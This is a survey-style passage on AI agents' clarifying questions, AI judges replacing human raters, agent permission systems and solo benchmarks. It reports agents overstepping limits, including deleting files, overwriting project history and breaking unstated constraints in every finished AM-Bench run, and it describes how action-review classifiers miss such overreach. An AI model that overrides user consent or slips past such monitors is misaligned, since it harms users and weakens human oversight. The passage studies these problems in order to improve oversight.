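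A reply can also be informative without helping the agent complete its task. In an example from *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers reveals something about them but can't affect the choice, while asking about an arrival deadline could settle it. To measure how much a question helps, CLEAT runs the rest of the task several times from the same point, with and without the question, keeping the user's hidden goal the same. If the agent succeeds in 70% of the runs with the question and 50% of the runs without it, the question is worth 0.2. A small companion model learns to predict these differences, and when the agent is in use, it asks a question only if the predicted difference is positive.

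Huang and colleagues tested whether a 4B model asked for clarification when instructions were vague and went ahead when they were clear. It made the right choice 65.7% of the time before training, 66.1% after GRPO on task outcomes alone, and 84.0% after CLEAT. Outcome training with a simulated user hardly changed this skill, although it improved the same model's travel planning from 26.7% to 42.3%. CLEAT's drawback is that it requires rerunning a conversation from an earlier point, which is impossible with a real customer.

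Running the task to test each question is also expensive, especially in software, where one attempt can take 30 steps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoided this by working out beforehand what good questions have in common. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports, which cut a coding agent's success from 43.8% to 23.7%, and estimated how much each kind mattered. Error messages came out as the most valuable, though the estimates overlapped. They then trained CLARITI, an 8B model that questions the user before a separate agent starts coding. Its reward has four equal parts:

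- whether the bug report already contains the answer;
- whether the questions differ from each other and from those on other bugs;
- whether the user could answer them, judged by whether the answer is in the original report;
- how valuable that kind of information is.

The coding agent fixed 22.4% of 250 bugs when it had only an incomplete report and 41.6% when it had the full report. With the incomplete report and CLARITI's questions it fixed 36.8%, and with GPT-5's questions it fixed 35.6%. The two results are about equal, differing by three bugs, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

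*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) uses a cruder test for questions about images. Part of its reward adds 0.5 if the reply changes the model's answer and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't, although the new answer isn't always better.

All of these methods give the simulated user the answer in advance and reward questions that extract it. This works well for an engineer who forgot to mention an error message, but less well for the manager, who may not have decided between her two products when she makes the request. The best question for her might be one that makes her think, and there would be no correct answer to score that question against.

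### Why more questions can fail to help

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, their model still asked 2.5 questions per bug, but success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. It asked users about things like the order in which the software runs its components, which someone reporting a bug wouldn't know. The exchanges took up the user's time and filled the agent's context with text it couldn't use. Deng and colleagues found a similar limit when they raised the number of questions the clarifier could ask. Average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then leveled off or fell.

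Training can improve results while reducing the number of questions a model asks. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a model trained to ask questions completed more retail tasks than the same model given only a prompt. It asked slightly fewer questions, and the share that turned up a relevant record was 19 to 27 percentage points higher.

Agents also make poor use of what users have already told them. Bao and colleagues hid parts of the simulated user's replies and told the agent that replies might be incomplete. The agent asked five times as often after an incomplete reply, but its success hardly changed, rising 1.9 points for an untrained model and falling 1.2 points for a trained one. It flagged as missing about half of the details it had already received, and telling it which details really were missing didn't make it act on them.

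### Finishing tasks as practice for helping

Outcome training also has a reasonable defense, which is that practice at finishing tasks makes an agent a better assistant even if nobody rewards it for consulting people. A more capable agent can look up what a weaker one would have to ask, and it can make better use of the answers it gets.

Bao and colleagues offer some support for outcome training in general, but not for practicing alone, since their agents practiced with a user. They trained a 4B model on task success with a user who always replied in full, then tested it with about 40% of the user's sentences missing. Success rose from 32.0% before training to 41.2% after it on retail tasks, and from 69.0% to 74.6% on a set of booking tasks. Any further gain from training with the incomplete replies was within the variation between runs. A 2B model gained only 2.6 points on the retail tasks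 but 23 on the booking tasks.

More skilled agents also seem to benefit more from answers. The clarifier from Deng and colleagues raised the success of an 8B agent by 2.4 points and that of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 by 6.4 points. But Huang and colleagues note that an agent that gets better at working alone may also gain less from asking. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the missing detail is something the agent could have found, like a file name, or something only the user can supply.

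In experiments by Sun and colleagues, training an agent on task success alone made it better at the job but worse at doing it the way the user wanted, which is a small version of what critics fear. The simulated users had preferences about how the agent should deal with them, such as asking questions only at the beginning or replying in a particular format. Training raised the agent's score for locating bugs from 38.6 to 56.8. But among sessions in which it asked anything, the share in which it followed the user's preference fell from 69% to 57%, and on web research tasks it fell from 65% to 48%. The score for how easy its questions were to answer barely changed.

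The same researchers then had 33 people with programming experience work on real bugs with three agents: GPT-5, a 36B model trained to ask good questions, and the untrained version of that model. GPT-5 resolved 85% of the bugs and the trained model resolved 71%. The trained model asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, while the other two agents did so in about 35%. Participants often complained that GPT-5 asked too little, yet they rated it 3.79 overall and the trained model 3.75. The untrained model resolved almost as many bugs as the trained one but scored only 3.45. People apparently valued both good questions and finished work, and a stronger agent could make up for asking less. However, participants could see the full bug description and the correct fix throughout. Their ratings reflect what the agents were like to work with, but participants had no priorities of their own that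 an agent could override.

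## AI raters in place of human raters

A program can check whether a bug fix works but not whether a hiring plan is good, so a rater has to judge the plan. People did this rating in early preference training, but developers now use language models for much of it, mainly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an AI preference at less than a cent.

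### What people still decide at each step

Even when people made all the comparisons, they judged only a sample of replies. The reward model trained on their choices then scored new replies, most of which nobody read.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced human raters with a model that rates replies by written principles, such as "Is the answer encouraging violence?" The model in training answers a prompt, then criticizes and rewrites its answer according to one principle after another. Developers fine-tune it on the final versions. Next, a language model reads a prompt, a principle and two replies, and picks the better reply. Developers use these choices to train a reward model in the usual way. Researchers call the general practice reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. People choose the principles and the prompts, but they don't make the individual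 comparisons.

Since late 2024, developers have also used *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for one particular prompt. In an example from Lambert, a user wants five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric has ten criteria, including that the reply names exactly five artifacts and that its language stimulates curiosity. A judge model marks each criterion as a pass (1) or a fail (0). In the simple version that *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the reward is the share of the $m$ criteria that the reply passes:

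$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i.$$

The choice of criteria can settle in advance whether a model should ask questions. Suppose a rubric for the manager's request has five equally weighted criteria: a headcount, start dates, salaries, an office location and a clear layout. The finished plan meets all five and scores 1. The reply with two questions and some sketched hires meets only the headcount and layout criteria, so it scores 0.4. If a sixth criterion rewards asking about any priority the request leaves open, the plan still scores higher, at 0.83 against 0.5. A developer who wanted the reply with questions to score higher would have to give that criterion much more weight than the others.

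Sometimes experts write the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each, in which the judge model cost about $12 in total. Often a language model writes the criteria. In one set of instructions that Lambert reproduces, the model receives a science question with an ideal answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and assigns their weights. People then decide little more than the instructions for writing rubrics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that generated rubrics often miss aspects of quality, count the same thing twice or reward the opposite of what people prefer.

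### How well AI labels match human ones

Model judges do well on narrow yes-or-no questions. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether each of 90 replies contained a specified violation. The model judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

An AI judge can agree with a human expert about as well as two experts agree with each other, yet often give a different answer on the cases where both experts agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an AI judge to classify what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it, with four possible outcomes. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.52 between the judge and a human expert and 0.54 between two experts. But on the cases where both experts agreed, the judge gave their answer only 44.9% of the time. It did much better, at 85.2%, when it only had to tell whether the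 model had kept or dropped the claim.

Results are weaker in expert work. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems, then gave three models the same comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest. On a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), agreement with the physicians' ranking was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, −0.20 for GPT-5.5 and −0.07 for the three combined. These figures are rough because there were only four systems to rank, and physicians who rated the same pair agreed only about three-quarters of the time. OpenEvidence, the company whose tool ranked first, supplied the questions and sent out the surveys.

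In law, scoring with a rubric may be a bigger problem than using an AI judge. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated legal documents at three intended levels of quality and had 51 lawyers assess them. When lawyers compared documents in pairs, their pooled ranking correlated 0.91 with the intended order. When they scored documents with rubrics that other legal experts had written, the correlation was 0.15, so most of the information about quality was lost even with human raters. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated only weakly with the lawyers', at 0.20 with rubrics and 0.38 with comparisons. The better documents were also longer, and the researchers estimate that length accounts for up to two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them, so the real advantage of comparisons may be smaller.

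An experiment on creative teamwork shows how AI raters could mislead someone studying augmentation. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) gave teams access to AI at different points in a task. Human raters and a panel of ten models both rated the proposals higher when teams had access. The timing of access changed the human ratings by 0.59 standard deviations but made essentially no difference to the models' ratings. A company that relied on the models' ratings would conclude that it doesn't matter when its employees start using AI.

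### Errors that don't average out

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but doesn't reduce the bias.

One such bias is that AI judges prefer their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favored their own answers, with or without a rubric. Telling the models who wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect, which suggests that they were responding more to a familiar style than to a name.

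AI judges can favor their own text even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could verify, such as a ban on commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when the text was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

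Panels help less than one might expect because different models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, using items that 100 people had also labeled. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

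independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is $9/4.13 \approx 2.2$. However many similar judges a developer adds, the number can't exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones may not fix this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

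These errors matter for training too. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with rubric rewards from five different judges, and the choice of judge alone changed the results substantially. Averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge. Giving confident judges more weight and dropping the attempts on which judges disagreed most worked better. The dropped attempts are natural candidates for human review.

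### Helping the rater instead

Developers can also use AI to make human raters better. OpenAI tried this in 2022 with model-written critiques of summaries, and in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

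Another proposal is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier experiments debate helped only when the debaters knew things the person didn't. In their own one-round test, raters did no better with a debate than without help. The test was weak because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and the raters had a lot of text to read.

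Their main experiment, at Google DeepMind, combined assistance with *routing*, or sending only some cases to people. An AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending people only those sentences, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Showing the raters the AI's search results and quoted evidence, without its verdict, added another 2 points.

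Two later experiments tested similar methods on harder and more varied tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on science, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Routing between them |
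|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% with evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.3 points below the better of the two, on average |

Assisted people together with an AI can beat both unassisted people and the AI, but only the fact-checking experiment shows a clear gain. Even in that experiment, assisted raters who judged every sentence themselves didn't surpass the AI. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the assisted round was open to people who had taken part before. When the researchers tested the pool again, unassisted raters had improved and seeing the evidence no longer helped, while seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters worse.

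In the newest experiment, Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and people were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong. Someone who always knew which to trust would therefore score $65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0\%$. People's errors also correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60), which makes a person a more useful second opinion than another model. But no routing method reliably identified when to use the person's answer.

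Assistance made raters less able to correct the model's mistakes. On items the model got wrong, raters who saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. On items the model got right, assisted raters' accuracy was 7.3 points higher. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who tracked only that number would miss the loss. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain some of it. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions where the AI had low confidence. AI assistance raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions.

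### Whether judgment moves up or thins out

Jain and colleagues expect that even if AI raters take over the labeling, people would still write the rules, supply examples for training the raters and check the results. They also argue that people are right by definition on questions about what people want. *Thomson* (2026) describes a version of this arrangement, in which expert annotations supply the starting criteria for model judges and the standard for testing them. A rule can also have far more influence than a single comparison, since one sentence about leaving important choices to users could affect millions of ratings.

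The opposing concern is that AI judges have to interpret the rules they apply, and fewer people see how they do it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common practice in which experts rate a convenient sample, researchers check that a model agrees with them, and the model then works without expert labels. It cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, so a respectable average can hide a dimension on which the judge is nearly useless. The lawyers' results add to this concern, because the lawyers recognized differences between documents that the written criteria largely missed.

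AI raters can replace human judgment or assist it, depending largely on which cases people still see. If people review only the cases on which AI judges disagree, they miss the errors the judges share. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, including 29 wrong labels that people would not have reviewed under this approach.

A random audit can catch such errors if it is large enough. Suppose a judge makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 comparisons. An audit of 1,000 comparisons has less than a 10% chance of including at least one of these mistakes, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 comparisons. At Lambert's prices, the larger audit costs between $30,000 and $300,000. A million AI labels cost less than $10,000, while a million human labels cost at least $1 million. Developers can therefore afford to keep having people check individual cases,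 though those people still have to recognize the mistakes.

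## Agent scaffolds and how often they consult the user

How often an agent consults the user depends on the model's training and on decisions by the company that turns the model into an agent. One product may ask permission before every command, while another built on the same model may work for hours without asking anything.

### Where a person can step in

Suppose the manager gives her hiring request to an agent that can read the company's accounts and post job advertisements. The scaffold sends the model her request, standing instructions (the *system prompt*) and a list of tools. The model outputs a *tool call*, such as a request to open the payroll file. The scaffold runs the call and returns the result, and the model makes its next call. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call, which returns control to the manager.

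| When she can step in | What she might decide | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | Which product comes first | Instructions about when to ask |
| Before an action | Whether the agent may post an advertisement | Permission rules |
| During the run | What to do if an engineer has just resigned | A tool for asking questions, or a way to interrupt |
| At the end | Whether the plan is acceptable | How the product displays the work, and whether she can undo it |

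An agent can consult her constantly at one of these points and never at another. Approving access to the payroll file gives her no say over the delayed product, so an agent could ask for her approval thirty times and still choose all of her priorities.

Permission rules are also stronger than instructions, because a scaffold can block a tool call even when the model ignores its instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests instructing Claude never to send a payment itself, even if someone says they have approved it. Because Claude could still ignore that instruction, Anthropic also advises developers to have a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

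### What OpenAI suggests to developers

OpenAI's August 2025 guide to GPT-5 includes sample instructions that developers can paste into their own agents. OpenAI describes the model as able to work under tight control or make most decisions itself. For developers who want the model to have more autonomy, the guide offers an optional "persistence" text. Under these instructions, the model should keep working until it has solved the problem. Instead of asking the user to confirm an assumption, it should pick the most reasonable one and record it for the user to read afterwards. A hiring agent with these instructions would choose the delayed product and mention the choice in its final report.

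The same guide has a text for making the model less eager, but most of it is about searching less. One version allows at most two tool calls and an answer that may not be fully correct. If the model needs more time, it should report its open questions and wait for the user to confirm. An agent given this text would stop sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily leave more decisions to the manager.

OpenAI also recommends different thresholds for consulting the user, depending on the tool. A shopping agent should readily check with the user before paying but almost never before searching. This fits the earlier calculation of when to ask, because a mistaken payment does more harm than a mistaken search.

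Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that the model sometimes stopped to ask for clarification or next steps. Cursor considered these interruptions unnecessary, so it told the model to almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan, and to make the changes for the user to accept or reject. The push toward automation came from the scaffold here, because GPT-5 still asked more after training than Cursor wanted. Cursor's approach is reasonable for code that a user can inspect and undo. The manager could reject a finished hiring plan just as easily, but she would first have to notice that the model had chosen her priorities.

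OpenAI went further in the default prompt for Codex, its programming agent. According to the prompt in OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent should make reasonable assumptions and not end with clarifying questions unless "truly blocked". It also shouldn't stop at a plan unless the user asked for one. But it must stop and ask if files change unexpectedly, and it can't use destructive commands unless the user requests or approves them.

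According to the guide, OpenAI tuned this prompt on internal evaluations of qualities including correctness, completeness and "bias for action". The guide recommends even more autonomy when developers run evaluations, "though in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". OpenAI's later *Model guidance* keeps this remark. OpenAI is acknowledging that the best setup for a test, which often has no user to answer questions, may be worse for customers.

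The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, notes that the GPT-6.2 Astra model may propose a next step and wait if the user's intent is unclear. For longer tasks, OpenAI again suggests a bias towards action, but one of its sample texts lists four reasons to stop and ask: a significant change in scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision the user needs to make, and an irreversible or destructive step. This gives the manager more chance to set priorities than the persistence text did, provided the model recognizes that they are hers to set. Another sample text discourages stopping with a partial answer unless the model cannot proceed.

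GPT-6.2 can also use a tool that sends the user a question while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, which reduces the burden of each question. In the earlier hiring example, that burden on the manager was 0.15, and the model needed to be about 81% sure of her priority before skipping the question. If she can answer while the agent keeps working, and the burden falls to 0.05, the threshold rises to about 94%. The size of the reduction depends on the task. Here, the agent can look up salaries while it waits, but it can't settle the order of the hires until she answers.

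Anthropic's current guidance offers developers one instruction that makes Claude implement changes by default and infer what an unclear request means, and another that makes it research and recommend until the user clearly asks for changes. Anthropic also warns that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026, might delete files or post to external services without asking, and supplies an instruction that requires it to get confirmation first. Developers can therefore instruct an agent to defer to users, though none of these guides measures how well the instructions work.

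### Why companies stopped asking about every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before editing any file or running any command on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because if 3 commands in 100 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%.

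Anthropic commissioned a better test, a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so repetition probably made people less attentive.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers worked in a practice environment with no code of their own to lose, so developers protecting a real project might be more careful.

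Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences between the users or their projects may explain some of the gap.

All of these figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation prompts don't produce safe behavior. He wants more independent evidence that auto mode is secure, particularly against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

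In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review, which it calls *auto mode*, the default in Claude Code on individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit its own project without review. A second model, the *classifier*, checks most other actions, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

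In tests of an earlier version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action themselves.

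Deciding what a user has consented to is part of a human reviewer's job, so auto mode replaces some human judgment. But it mostly replaces approvals that users were giving with little thought, and it doesn't address the manager's priorities. If she had asked the agent to advertise the jobs, the classifier could approve the advertisement no matter which product the new engineer would work on.

Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a saved set of instructions relies on them, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Skipping command approvals doesn't require this, since Anthropic's developer documentation describes a question tool that still reaches the user when permission checks are off. Someone who uses auto mode to avoid routine approval prompts therefore also gets an agent that is less likely to ask what they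 want. Anthropic's figures on auto mode don't measure the size of this effect.

Cursor has made a similar change. According to company figures in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some corporate customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that the classifier interrupts people less, but they don't show whether it protects them better, because Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it lets through.

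### Reviewing a plan instead of each command

Claude Code also has a more collaborative *plan mode*, in which Claude reads files, explores the project and writes a proposal, normally without being able to edit the source code. The user can rewrite the proposal in a text editor or return it to Claude with comments. After approving the proposal, the user chooses whether to check each edit or let Claude carry out the plan in auto mode.

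Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to use their judgment more when reviewing an agent's plan than when deciding whether to let it run a command. The comparison isn't controlled, though. People who choose plan mode may expect to revise the plan, a rejection can mean a small correction, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command.

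Plan mode would help the manager if the proposal showed which product the agent put first. She could then change the priority before the agent posted any advertisements. But she would have to select plan mode herself, because new sessions normally start in auto mode.

An agent should be able to ask the user questions during a run even when the user has approved a good plan, because the plan can't settle everything. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* points out that a user may discover unknowns deep in the work, and that Claude has to make its best guess when it meets one. If an agent makes ten independent guesses over a long run, and each has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time.

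### The same models on four scaffolds

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. Coding evaluations don't measure whether such a change makes an agent consult people more or less. *AM-Bench*, an October 2026 benchmark of incomplete and ambiguous tasks, directly counts agents' requests to people.

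Huang and colleagues adapted 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting folder permissions. They prepared one complete version of each task and six others in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times on each of four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Agents asked for information in 31.8% of runs when the request left out the goal but in only 4.9% when it left out the constraints. When the constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, and every finished run broke one of those constraints. The test is harsh, since the scheduling request invited the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, but the evaluators counted opening protected files as a violation. Still, the user should decide what an agent may do, and agents rarely asked about it.

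Nobody answered the agents' requests, so the researchers had to estimate what answers would have been worth. They replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and scaffold on the complete version:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)J + CF.$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $F$ is the success rate on the complete version. When goals were missing, average success rose from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. When constraints were missing, it rose from zero to only 3.2%, mainly because so few agents asked. The estimates assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent uses it properly. The experiments by Bao and colleagues suggest this is optimistic.

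The share of runs in which agents consulted the user, averaged over the six incomplete versions, depended on the combination of model and scaffold.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
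| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

NullClaw accounts for nearly all of the difference in average request rate between the four scaffolds. When it is included, the choice of scaffold seems to matter more than the choice of model, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points between scaffolds and 3.9 between models. Among the other three scaffolds, the model matters more, with standard deviations of 0.9 points between scaffolds and 2.7 between models.

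Even NullClaw had a large effect on only three of the five models. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked nearly 16 times as often on NullClaw as on OpenClaw, so its training can't be the only reason it rarely asked on OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 10% of runs or fewer on every scaffold. That looks more like a result of training, although the model might ask more often on a scaffold with a better way to ask.

The estimated benefit of getting answers was also larger on NullClaw, where agents asked more often. With answers, average success would rise from 19.9% to 36.0% on NullClaw and from 22.2% to 29.6% on Codex. The experiment compared whole scaffolds rather than varying one feature at a time, so it doesn't show why agents ask more on NullClaw. The researchers also ran Codex in a non-interactive mode with approvals turned off, so it may have asked less often than it would with a person at the keyboard.

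## Benchmarks that score the model working alone

Most benchmarks are *solo evaluations*, which score a model working without a person. An agent that stops to ask what the user wants will usually fail the task, because nobody is there to answer. Critics argue that developers improve whatever they measure, so years of solo testing produce models that work better alone than with people.

### How a test score can shape a model

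Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a company has 20 candidate versions and releases the one that scores best working alone. Suppose also that skill at working alone and skill at helping people have a correlation of 0.3 across these versions, a number invented for illustration. On average, the released version will be 1.87 standard deviations above the typical candidate at working alone but only 0.56 above it at helping. Choosing by helpfulness would have raised the average gain in helping to 1.87. The company has missed most of the possible improvement in helping, but its choice would make the model a worse helper than the typical candidate, on average, only if the correlation were negative.

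Benchmarks can also become training material. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out in a note on the limits of its best-known measurement that any task a program can grade can serve as an environment for reinforcement learning (METR, 2026). The agent that scored zero for asking about the date format had no user to answer it. If a benchmark has no user, the practice tasks that developers model on it probably won't have one either.

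Scores influence buyers too. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), some chief executives have radically changed their strategy because METR's chart of AI progress led them to think AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.

### What METR's time horizon measures

That chart shows the *time horizon*, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

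$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma(a - b \log_2 t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this probability is one half, $t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$.

In its January 2026 note, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

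A model with a five-hour horizon may work for much less than five hours, since agents are usually much faster than people. It is also unreliable on tasks of that length. If $b$ were 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, the model's success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about an hour or less.

Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

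METR describes the time horizon as the amount of human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. The human professionals used for comparison generally get the same instructions as the agent. This makes the comparison fair, but it means they work with as little context as a new hire who knows nothing about the company. None of the tasks in the suite that METR described in January involves an extended exchange with a person. METR therefore says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

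The hiring plan couldn't be one of these tasks because METR would have to state which product comes first and how much cash to keep, and those decisions belong to the manager.

METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six models, including the two that top the research group Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. These results suggest that high scores on checkable tasks overstate how much a company can delegate. The models still worked alone, so the results don't show how well they would work with the company's employees.

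Coding benchmarks omit much the same things. SWE-bench gives an agent real bug reports and scores it much as outcome training does, by running tests on its final code. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) object in *CentaurEval* that such benchmarks give the agent a well-defined task with complete requirements, so they don't test whether it could help someone work out the requirements. In the CLARITI experiments, removing information from bug reports cut a coding agent's success by nearly half.

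The rule is even plainer in AutomationBench, in which agents do office work at small simulated companies. Zapier, which sells automation software, scores only the data an agent leaves behind and ignores its reply, according to its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. An agent that updated the right records without explanation would score as well as one that also listed every assumption it made.

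### Proposals to score the team

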